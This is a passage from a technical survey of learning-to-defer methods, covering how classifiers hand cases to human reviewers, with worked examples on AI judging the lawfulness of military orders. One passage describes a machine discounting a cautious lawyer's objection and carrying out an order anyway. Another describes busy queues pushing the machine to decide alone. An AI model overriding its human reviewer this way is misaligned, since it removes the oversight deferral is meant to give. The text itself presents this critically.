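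Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that these small rewards for wrong answers can ruin the classifier. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss, asking the reviewer adds 0.1, and the reviewer is always wrong about some kind of case. With 100 possible answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true answer a share of only 10% and each wrong answer 0.9%. A model trained on limited data can easily confuse answers with such small shares. With two possible answers, the shares are 92% and 8%, which are much easier to tell apart. A system that only had to classify orders as lawful or unlawful would probably be affected little, but one that also had to name the rule an order broke might be affected more. Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated this problem on photographs in 100 categories, with a larger network in place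 of a human reviewer.

They proposed two post hoc repairs, which set the deferral rule after the classifier is trained. The simpler one trains everything with no penalty for consulting the reviewer and adds the penalty only when it applies the deferral rule, so the operator can change the penalty without retraining the model. That would suit military orders, because waiting an hour for a lawyer does little harm before a planned strike and a great deal under fire. The other repair freezes the classifier and trains a separate rejector. The rejector's loss is the classifier's loss for each case it keeps, and the reviewer's loss plus the penalty for each case it hands over.

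*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that when there is one reviewer, all errors count equally and there is no fee for deferring, post-hoc training amounts to ordinary classification on the records where exactly one of the machine and the reviewer was right. The other records drop out because the result is the same whoever decides. If the machine and the reviewer are each 90% accurate and err independently, 180 records in 1,000 are useful for training. If they share half their errors, only 100 are.

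The rejector also needs information that helps predict when the reviewer will be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studied models that pass hard cases to other models, and found that when the second model's answers are hard to predict, a learned rule may only apply a threshold to the first model's confidence. Similarly, if a legal adviser's answers depended on phone calls that the records did not mention, a system trained to defer to the adviser would probably end up doing selective prediction, deferring when its own confidence is low.

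In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) reweight the data in two ways, one favouring cases the machine handles well and the other favouring cases the reviewer handles well. The method then decides whether to defer each case based on the ratio of its two weights. Depending on the reweighting, it reproduces Chow's rule or takes the reviewer's accuracy into account.

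### Perfect solutions that training misses

Consistency guarantees apply to models that can represent any function, which real models can't do. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on artificial data for which a linear classifier and a linear rejector could together make no errors. The simulated human was perfect on one side of a line, and a linear classifier could separate the classes on the other side. Training with the 2020 loss gave 89.1% accuracy, and training with the one-vs-all loss gave 91.8%.

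The 2020 loss fails here because it never stops training the classifier on cases that the reviewer will decide. When the radiologist is right about a pneumonia patient, that loss cannot fall below 1.39, which it reaches when "pneumonia" and "defer" each have a share of one half. Every such case keeps pulling the model towards an even split, and a small model wastes its limited capacity on answers it will never have to give. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the loss with

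−2 ln(share of the true answer + R × share of "defer").

If the radiologist is right, the new loss falls to zero once "clear" has no share, however the other two options divide the total. The classifier then doesn't have to get those cases right itself. The new loss reached 97.9% on the artificial data. The older loss of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2%, because it too is guaranteed to find a perfect solution if one exists. But on a CIFAR-10 test without such a solution, the older loss reached only 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for the new one.

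The new loss can have several low points, and gradient descent may settle in one that is not the lowest. For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues offered an exact method that counts errors directly. Each training case gets one yes-or-no variable for whether the reviewer decides it and another for whether the classifier gets it wrong, and an integer-programming solver searches for the best combination of values. With 1,000 noisy training cases, on which the best possible error was about 7.5%, the exact method had an error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the 2020 loss 21.4%. The exact method can also cap deferrals, but it is slow on large datasets and works only with linear models, although these can use features extracted by a large pretrained network.

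Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their new loss was also consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is, and placed it in a family of losses that replace the logarithm with other functions. When the penalty for deferring is something other than the reviewer's error rate, such as a fee, only one member of the family keeps every guarantee. The proofs also count all of the machine's own errors equally, so they do not cover a system that judges orders and for which firing on civilians is worse than cancelling a strike.

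On real data, the choice of loss has made little difference. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses, including the ones described above. System accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predicting reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on photographs. Some of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests on hate speech, selective prediction scored 92.6% and their own loss scored 92.4%. They advise starting with a simple method, which is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and defer to the reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right.

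### Splitting the two estimates apart

In the latest criticism of the 2020 loss, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue that its basic idea, treating "defer" as an extra answer, is wrong. The probabilities of the possible answers have to add up to 100%, but the reviewer's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100% whatever those probabilities are. Softmax forces the answers' probabilities and the reviewer's accuracy to share the same total.

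This happens in the X-ray example, where the step that lowers the classifier's score for "clear" is twice as large when the radiologist was right as when she was wrong, although her answer adds no information about the correct label. With several reviewers, the step is multiplied by one plus the number who were right, so easy cases dominate the training. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) similarly finds that with one reviewer the classifier underfits only under extra assumptions, but with several reviewers the loss itself causes the underfitting.

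Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax only for the answers and give each reviewer a separate yes-or-no output that predicts whether that reviewer is right. The training loss is the sum of an ordinary classification loss for the answers and an ordinary loss for the reviewer predictions. When this loss is minimized, the model's outputs are directly the probabilities that the deferral rule needs. The two parts can share a network or use separate ones, which the designer can train one after the other without changing the solution.

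With one reviewer and two separate networks, this is essentially the simple method that the 2020 loss was meant to improve on. It gives up the advantage of a classifier that specialises in what the reviewer gets wrong. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, help explain why that may not matter much any more. They proved that, for suitably chosen kinds of model, the extra error from training the classifier first is at most the rejector's capacity divided by the classifier's. Capacity here is the largest number of cases that a kind of model can label in every possible way. Specialising matters less for a large classifier because it can learn nearly all the cases, whereas a small one can get only some of them right. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated human, the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier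 grew.

Montreuil and colleagues tested their loss on the answers of real people. They used CIFAR-10H, which records about 50 crowdworkers' answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A pretrained network stayed fixed while the researchers trained a final layer to classify and defer, with five recorded answers per photograph standing in for five reviewers. The average accuracy over three training runs was:

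| Method | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.0% |
| 2020 loss | 95.6% |
| One-vs-all loss | 95.7% |
| Separate outputs (2026) | 96.2% |

Deferral added about seven points, of which the new loss accounted for about half a point. The larger gain is less impressive because people are better than this classifier at recognising the photographs. Mozannar and Sontag put the average annotator's accuracy on CIFAR-10H at 95.2%, so the best system was only about a point better than one person working alone. The human answers were real, but each "reviewer" combined answers from different workers on different photographs, so the system could learn which photographs people find difficult but not the weaknesses of any particular person.

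### Learning from few human answers

Learning one person's weaknesses requires that person's answers, which are usually scarce. A hospital might have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, of which a newly hired radiologist has read 500. The classifier can learn from all 100,000, but the rejector needs examples that include the radiologist's answers, and only those 500 do.

A shortage of human answers favours training in stages. Basic joint training can use only the records that include the reviewer's answer, whereas staged training can build the classifier from all the records and then fit the rejector to the few with human answers. In Charusaie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, staged training was more accurate when the simulated human had labelled only a small part of the data. Joint training improved when the classifier was first trained on the other images, but it was still less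 accurate than staged training when human answers were scarce.

Missing human answers can also be filled in. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the human would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the rest, and then trained on all the photographs with the 2020 loss. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models without filled-in answers. The human was partly simulated: each answer was drawn at random from those crowdworkers had given for that photograph. This average annotator was right 95.2% of the time, so the separately trained system was no more accurate than sending everything to the human, although it answered about 79% of the photographs without the human, compared with 52% for the more accurate system.

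Filling in missing human answers works if the cases that have them are representative of the rest. A legal adviser's files probably would not be, since most of the orders in them would have been sent to the adviser after somebody found them doubtful. A model trained on those files would have to guess how the adviser would judge routine orders.

If the designer can choose which cases to show the reviewer, active learning can reduce the number of answers needed. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, starts with a large set of candidate rules for predicting when the reviewer errs. It shows the reviewer only cases for which the remaining rules give different predictions, discards every rule that doesn't fit the answers, and repeats. Then it uses a surviving rule to predict the reviewer's errors on the other cases, and trains the classifier and rejector on those predictions.

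Suppose cases lie along a line from easy to hard, and the reviewer is right up to some unknown point and wrong beyond it. Asking about a case near the middle of the remaining range roughly halves that range, so ten questions can locate the point to within about a thousandth of the line. Charusaie and colleagues proved a similar result for more complicated rules. Under their guarantees, each halving of the system's error requires roughly four times as many human answers when cases are chosen randomly, but only a roughly fixed number of additional answers with active learning.

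The proof assumes that one of the candidate rules predicts the reviewer's errors perfectly, and that some classifier and rejector together make no errors. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a person who might judge the same order differently on different days. A single careless answer could permanently eliminate the best candidate. The experiment used artificial cases on a line and a simulated human who was always right below 0.3 and always wrong above it. It therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with a lawyer.

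For military orders, records of unlawful orders would be the scarcest. If an adviser catches 80% of unlawful orders, estimating that share to within about eight percentage points takes around 100 of them. If 2% of real orders are unlawful, the adviser would have to judge 5,000 to see 100 unlawful ones. The doubtful cases matter most, and if they make up 30% of unlawful orders, as in the earlier example, collecting 100 of them would take nearly 17,000 real orders. A force would almost certainly have to write test orders instead, and active learning could help it choose which to show the adviser. Each test order would still need a correct answer to mark the adviser against, and that answer may be disputed. The Justice Department and most expert commentators, for example, reached opposite conclusions about whether the boat strikes were lawful.

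## Choosing whom to ask when reviewers differ, tire or are busy

The deferral rule described so far assumes one reviewer who is always free and equally accurate at all hours. A headquarters would have several people to ask, from a duty lawyer to a senior commander, and all of them would get tired and have other work. Montreuil and colleagues' separate-output loss can handle several reviewers, but they note that their analysis leaves out changes in reviewers' behaviour and limits on their availability.

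### Several reviewers

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give each reviewer a separate cost. A typical choice for the cost of deferring to reviewer j is

c_j = α_j × (1 if reviewer j is wrong, 0 if right) + β_j,

where α_j is the weight of that reviewer's errors and β_j is the fee for asking. If the machine decides, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is lowest when each case goes to whoever has the lowest expected cost on it, including the machine.

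The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier examples (H = 0.8, F = 0.1, fee 0.1) is a duty lawyer, and a senior lawyer is also available who makes fewer mistakes but has a higher fee (H = 0.95, F = 0.05, fee 0.3). Carrying out an unlawful order still counts as a loss of 10, and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1.

| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
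|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10p | below 2.5% |
| Ask the duty lawyer | 0.2 + 1.9p | 2.5% to 10.3% |
| Ask the senior lawyer | 0.35 + 0.45p | 10.3% to 44.8% |
| Refuse | 1 − p | above 44.8% |

The senior lawyer judges both lawful and unlawful orders better than the duty lawyer does, but the machine still sends her only the more suspicious ones. Her main advantage is that she misses fewer unlawful orders, which matters little when an order is very probably lawful. She also receives orders that the machine would otherwise have refused. When it could consult only the duty lawyer, it refused every order with more than a 27.6% chance of being unlawful.

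To train such a system, Mao, Mohri and Zhong extend the 2020 loss by giving each reviewer a "defer" option. The loss on one case is

−ln(share of the true answer) − Σ (1 − c_j) × ln(share of "defer to reviewer j"),

with the costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that a correct answer from a cheap reviewer counts for more than one from an expensive reviewer. The loss is consistent, but the guarantee gets weaker with each extra reviewer. It also lacks the guarantee of finding a perfect solution when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) supplied a family of losses that has this guarantee for several reviewers. Their proof excludes the logarithm, which was acceptable with one reviewer, because it requires a loss that stays finite as a share falls to zero.

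### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Sometimes the system can make a reviewer more useful by sending her more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both the reviewer and an information source for that reviewer, such as extra transaction details for a fraud analyst. Each source has a fee, and the system must choose before seeing what the source contains.

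The best rule has two steps. For each reviewer, the system first finds the information source with the lowest sum of expected loss and fee, with "no extra information" as one of the choices. It then adds each reviewer's own fee to that reviewer's sum and picks the reviewer with the lowest total. A source is worth sending to a reviewer only if it lowers that reviewer's expected loss by more than the source's fee.

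This can change who gets the case. If an order is 20% likely to be unlawful, the expected loss is 0.58 if the system asks the duty lawyer and 0.44 if it asks the senior lawyer. Suppose that retrieving surveillance footage of the target adds 0.05 to the loss but raises the duty lawyer's H from 0.8 to 0.9, and that the senior lawyer has already seen the footage. Asking the duty lawyer with the footage then has an expected loss of 0.43, so the system should send him both the order and the footage.

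The researchers proved that an obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the reviewer by a loss for choosing the source, can fail. In their example, the first reviewer has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way, so the first is the better choice. One version of the multiplied loss scores each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The lower score wins, so the system picks the second reviewer, because the first reviewer's score includes the 0.90 for a source that nobody would have used.

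One proposed method estimates each combination's error rate separately for cases that one fixed reviewer gets right and cases that reviewer gets wrong, then averages the two. It had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, but the margins were small. In one comparison on checking factual claims, its loss was 0.576, against 0.584 for a more standard method. In one on fraud detection, it was 0.253 against 0.258. All the reviewers were machine-learning models, so the experiments don't show whether a person given more to read would decide better.

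The system might also learn to correct a reviewer's answers before using them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth buying, but they become useful once the system learns to subtract the error. On four test datasets, a system that learned such corrections had lower costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

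For legal judgements, the correction would mean treating the reviewer's answer as evidence. Suppose a lawyer objects to 99% of unlawful orders but also to 60% of lawful ones. If an order is 5% likely to be unlawful, her objection raises the probability only to 8%, which is below the 9.1% at which the machine refuses when it decides alone. A machine that corrected for her caution would therefore carry out the order over her explicit objection. This may be statistically sound, but it is no longer deferral, because the human's decision does not stand, and it is hard to imagine an armed force accepting it.

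### Accuracy that changes during the day

Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at different times of day. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the terms used for orders, F rose from 17% to 28%. If a reviewer of orders deteriorated that much while H stayed at 0.8, the deferral band would shrink from 3.3–25.7% to 4.6–22.7%. However, the radiologists may have lowered their threshold for reporting cancer, in which case H would have risen too. The fall in specificity alone therefore does not show that they had become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

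Mou and colleagues adapt the deferral rule by adding the time, t. The system should defer when

P_t(reviewer correct | x) ≥ the highest probability that the machine gives to any answer, given x.

The machine's accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same all day because the task does not change. Tracking the time is therefore useful only if the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be right about that kind of case at some times of day and less likely at others.

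They built this rule in two ways. The simpler system has a separate "defer" output for each position in a session, so the fortieth case has a different output from the fourth. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its rejector takes as input the current case and whether the reviewer was right last time. That result is available for every case during training, but only for deferred cases in use, so after a case it doesn't defer, the rejector keeps the last result it received.

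The researchers compared both systems with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. They simulated the reviewers, whose accuracy followed the curves of three real crowdworkers for photographs and invented curves for hate speech.

| Task and simulated reviewer | Ordinary deferral | One output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
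| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, mild decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the three crowdworkers' actual answers, the recurrent network's gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers.

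These gains are probably larger than most reviewers would offer. The researchers chose the three crowdworkers from the 18, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Their chest X-ray test exaggerated the drift even more. They took the pattern of a working week from a study of tired radiology residents and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, but the resulting changes were too small to alter any deferral decision over the week. After they amplified the changes, their systems raised a standard measure of diagnostic ranking (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) from 0.79 to 0.84. They describe the result as a stress test.

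Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. Without feedback on whether the reviewer had been right, the recurrent network's accuracy on photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in the reviewer's accuracy.

That is fairly good news for a system that refers orders, since it might wait years to find out whether a lawyer was right. It could still use test orders to learn that advisers do worse at the end of a night shift, but it would be unlikely to notice that a particular adviser was having a bad night.

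### When deferral itself causes the fatigue

In Mou and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer's accuracy depends on the time, regardless of how many cases she has received. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make it depend on the number of cases the machine has sent her. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. In their model, accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%.

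Each deferral then makes the reviewer less accurate on later cases. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of the first 20 cases she receives and 75% of the rest. The machine is 90% sure of its answers to the first 20 cases of the day and 60% sure of its answers to the next 20. A system that compares only current accuracies defers all 40, since the reviewer is always the more accurate of the two, and makes four fewer errors on average than the machine alone. A system that lets the machine answer the first 20 and sends the reviewer the next 20 while she is fresh makes seven fewer.

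Making that choice requires planning, so Zhang and colleagues train the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its sequences of actions. The system is rewarded for each correct final decision and penalized if the number of deferrals goes outside set limits. They report higher accuracy than existing methods when the machine decides the same share of cases, including with simulated reviewers whose pattern of fatigue was new to the system. However, all the human answers were simulated, and a simulated reviewer's chance of error depended only on workload, not on the difficulty of the case. The model also leaves out recovery within a session, so taking a break does not reduce a reviewer's fatigue.

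### Learning while reviewers come and go

A system might have to learn about its reviewers after deployment, as people go off shift and new ones arrive. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, for the case where the system finds out only whether the action it chose was correct. If it defers to one lawyer, for example, it doesn't find out what another would have said.

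With this kind of feedback, the system may stop consulting a reviewer who makes a few early mistakes, and so never get the evidence that she is usually right or has since recovered from a bad night. Dang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by occasionally picking an option at random. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, its total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule of the same kind grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, halving the average extra loss per case takes eight times as many cases.

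The method's random choices include the machine's own possible answers as well as the available reviewers. A system that judges orders would therefore sometimes fire or refuse at random to learn, which would be indefensible. A designer could restrict the random choices to reviewers, so that the machine occasionally sends an order to a lawyer it would not normally pick. Even then, the method needs prompt feedback on whether the lawyer was right.

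### The price of a busy reviewer

So far the penalty for asking a reviewer has been fixed, but a reviewer's time is worth more when many cases need it. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that if each person or model must take a set share of the cases, the best rule gives each case to whoever has the highest accuracy on it after subtracting a "shadow price" for their capacity. Suppose a reviewer can take 10% of cases. The system ranks all cases by how much more accurate she would be than the machine, and sends her the top 10%. If she is 8 percentage points more accurate on the last case that fits, her shadow price is 8 points higher than the machine's, and the machine handles every case where her advantage is smaller.

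A yearly or daily share does not show how long each case waits. A reviewer who can decide 10 cases an hour spends an average of six minutes on each. If 8 arrive each hour, she is free a fifth of the time, but queues still form because cases sometimes arrive close together and some take longer than six minutes. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times, the average time from referral to answer is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, of which the review takes six.

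If 12 cases arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing by two cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 16 cases are waiting, and a new one would wait more than an hour and a half. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general condition for preventing this, that cases must arrive more slowly than all the reviewers together can decide them. A second equally fast reviewer would bring the average time for 12 cases an hour down to about nine minutes.

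Each extra referral also delays the cases behind it. At 8 an hour, one more case adds an average of two and a half hours of delay, half an hour of it for that case and two hours spread over the others. Suppose each hour that an order spends with the reviewer costs 0.1, a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal, and her time is otherwise free. The fee for asking is then 0.1 times the total delay that one more referral causes. For the reviewer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the deferral band changes as follows:

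| Referrals per hour | Average time to answer | Delay added by one more | Fee | Deferral band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.4 hours | 0.04 | 1.7% to 29.7% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 0.25 | 4.3% to 22.4% |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 10 hours | 1.00 | none |
| 12 | no limit | no limit | no limit | none |

The band disappears at about 8.75 referrals an hour, so asking the reviewer is no longer worthwhile at 9 an hour, even though she can still keep up. The system should send her no more than 8.75 an hour, however many doubtful orders arrive. At that rate she would be idle about an eighth of the time.

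### Deciding by the length of the queue

The system can do better than rely on averages, because it can track how many cases are waiting and adjust. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this for social media, where posts far outnumber reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

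Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm and send the posts in between to a person. Lykouris and Weng criticise this for two reasons. Arrivals and staffing vary, so fixed thresholds send too many posts when reviewers are overloaded and too few when they have time to spare. The thresholds also apply to a post's expected harm, which doesn't reliably show how much a review would help. A post that is usually harmless but occasionally very dangerous may need a reviewer, while a borderline post that could do only slight harm or slight good hardly needs one. Similarly, a military lawyer's time would be better spent reviewing an order for a strike with a 5% chance of hitting a hospital than an order to delay a supply truck, even if the delay is as likely to be legal as not.

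Their algorithm first calculates the expected loss if no human reviews a post, by multiplying the expected harm of the machine's better option by how long people will keep viewing the post. It sends the post for review if the weighted loss is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, she gets a post from the type with the longest queue, after queue lengths are adjusted for how long each type takes to review. If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the guaranteed limit on the algorithm's average extra loss only doubles, whereas the loss from using only the machine or only humans can quadruple.

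While a post waits for review, the platform keeps or removes it according to the machine's provisional decision. An order needs a provisional decision too, and if that decision is to hold fire, a longer queue means that mostly lawful orders are temporarily refused for longer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for a language model whose doubtful answers go to a queue of experts. The system should defer when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for asking plus the penalty for all the future delay one more case would cause. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Each round, one question arrived and the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review.

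These costs determine how unsure the system must be of an answer before it should defer. On the last question of a run, it should defer if its answer is less than 69% likely to be right and no cases are waiting. This threshold falls to 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. With eight waiting, the queue was full and the system had to answer the question itself. The threshold for earlier questions is never above 69%, because deferring them can also delay later questions.

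The system has to estimate the model's reliability while it is running, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use a pessimistic estimate for any confidence level with little evidence, so it defers those cases and collects more. A version that used plain averages could overestimate reliability after a few lucky answers, stop deferring at that confidence level, and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate.

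Researchers measured a model's confidence by asking it each question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. This measure was informative on mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions, where the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a queue-aware system that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best system that learned from the experts' answers.

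Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are never wrong, as do Saketos and colleagues. If the system treated a fallible lawyer's answers as the truth, it would learn how often the machine agreed with her. It would count the machine as wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with her, and as right whenever they made the same mistake.

A queue-aware rule also makes the machine decide more cases alone when reviewers are busiest. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* does this explicitly by raising the tolerated error rate until referrals fit the reviewers' capacity. Doubtful orders would probably be most frequent in the first days of a war, when lawyers have the least time. If an order were 6% likely to be unlawful, a machine using the costs given here would refer it on a quiet day but carry it out without asking on a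 busy one.

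## What lets a human and an AI together beat both

Deferral rules make the best use of the available reviewers, but the combined system may still be less accurate than its better member working alone. Complementarity means that the human and the AI together do better than the better of the two. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

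L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)},

where each L is the average loss on the same set of cases. If the human is 80% accurate and the AI 90%, a team that is 91% accurate meets the condition. A team that is 89% accurate does not, although the human gained nine points from working with the AI.

Meeting the condition is little evidence that a team performs well. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a very unskilled human and a very inaccurate AI can meet it by performing slightly less badly together. The condition also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it takes, and nobody can check whether a team meets it until the true answers are known.

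### Error overlap

Take 100 yes-or-no cases, of which an AI gets 90 right and a human 80. How well they could do together depends on their error overlap, which is how often they are wrong on the same cases. Here are two possibilities:

| | Both wrong on 5 | Both wrong on 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 79 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 11 |
| Only the human right | 5 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 9 |
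| Right with perfect routing | 95 | 91 |

A deferral system only chooses whether the human or the AI decides, so it can't correct a case that both would get wrong. Even if it always made the best choice, it would reach 95 in the first column and 91 in the second.

Real routing is imperfect. In the first column, the human and the AI disagree on 20 cases, and the AI is right on 15 of them. Both are right on 75 other cases, so the system gets those right however it routes them. To beat the AI's 90, it must route more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly, or over 75%. In the second column, it must route more than 11 of the 12 disagreements correctly, or over 91.7%, which means all of them. The system has to be right on the disagreements more often than the AI is, which is harder when the AI is much more accurate than the human or when their errors overlap heavily.

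A deferral system also has to choose before the human answers, so it doesn't know which cases are disagreements. If it deferred 20 cases at random from the first column, they would include on average one that only the human gets right and three that only the AI gets right, for a net loss of two. For a net gain, it must defer the cases only the human gets right at more than three times the rate of those only the AI gets right. In the second column, it must defer them at more than eleven times the rate.

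If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2 of the 100 cases (10% of 20%). A legal adviser's and a machine's errors would probably overlap more, because both would read the same order and much the same law. If the Justice Department's opinion on the boat strikes was wrong, a machine trained to follow it and a lawyer bound by it would both approve the strikes, and no routing rule could correct the error.

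Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a rule which only picks one of the available answers can never achieve complementarity. This doesn't rule out deferral under the usual definition, because the proof uses a stricter benchmark. It compares the team with the better answer on each case, which in the first column means 95 right, while the usual definition only requires more than 90. Passing the stricter benchmark takes an answer that neither member gave. Averaging can produce one for numerical estimates, but not for yes-or-no questions, which have no answer in between. For example, if 10 civilians are near a target and the two estimates are 8 and 12, the average is better than either.

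### Pooling the evidence

A team can combine what both members know instead of choosing one to decide. In signal detection terms, pooling adds the two judges' suspicion scores for an order. If the judges are equally good, this doubles the distance between the average scores of lawful and unlawful orders. If the noise in their scores, meaning variation unrelated to lawfulness, is independent, it partly cancels, and the spread of the total grows only by a factor of √2. Since d′ is the distance divided by the spread, it also rises by a factor of √2. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, applies the same reasoning to how people combine sensory evidence, such as a voice and the movement of the speaker's lips.

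When the noise is correlated, less of it cancels. The classical formula for the best possible combination is

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where d₁ and d₂ are the judges' separate d′ values, d is the pair's, and ρ is the correlation of their noise. The table below applies it to two judges who are each 75% accurate on an equal mix of lawful and unlawful orders. It also gives the accuracy of the best deferral rule that sees only one judge's score before deciding whether to hand the order to the other.

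| ρ | Both wrong | Perfect routing | Ideal pooling | Best deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 83% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

Perfect routing has the highest numbers, but it requires knowing who is right, which can't be determined from the scores. Ideal pooling is the best possible use of the two scores alone, so a ceiling calculated by counting shared errors may be far above what a team can reach. Deferral achieves at least three-quarters of the gain from pooling, and at ρ = 0 it consults the second judge on only about half of the orders. Correlation between the judges reduces the gain more than using deferral instead of pooling does.

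Unlike deferral, pooling can find the right answer when each judge alone would miss it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. Unlawful orders are presumably rare too. Suppose 2% of orders are unlawful, and a machine and a lawyer each object to 80% of unlawful orders (H = 0.8) and 10% of lawful ones (F = 0.1). If their errors are independent, one objection makes an order 14% likely to be unlawful, and two make it 57% likely.

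### Why ideal pooling never hurts and real pooling can

The pooling formula can be rearranged as

d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρ·d₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. The pair is therefore never worse than the first judge alone and, by symmetry, never worse than the second. A judge who adds nothing gets a weight of zero. For a 90% accurate AI and an 80% accurate human, the human's weight is zero when ρ is about 0.66. Equally good judges gain at every correlation below 1, but the gain becomes tiny as ρ approaches 1.

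But the ideal weights depend on d₁, d₂ and ρ, which a real team rarely knows. The next table shows what happens if the 90% accurate AI and the 80% accurate human give their scores equal weight:

| ρ | Ideal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

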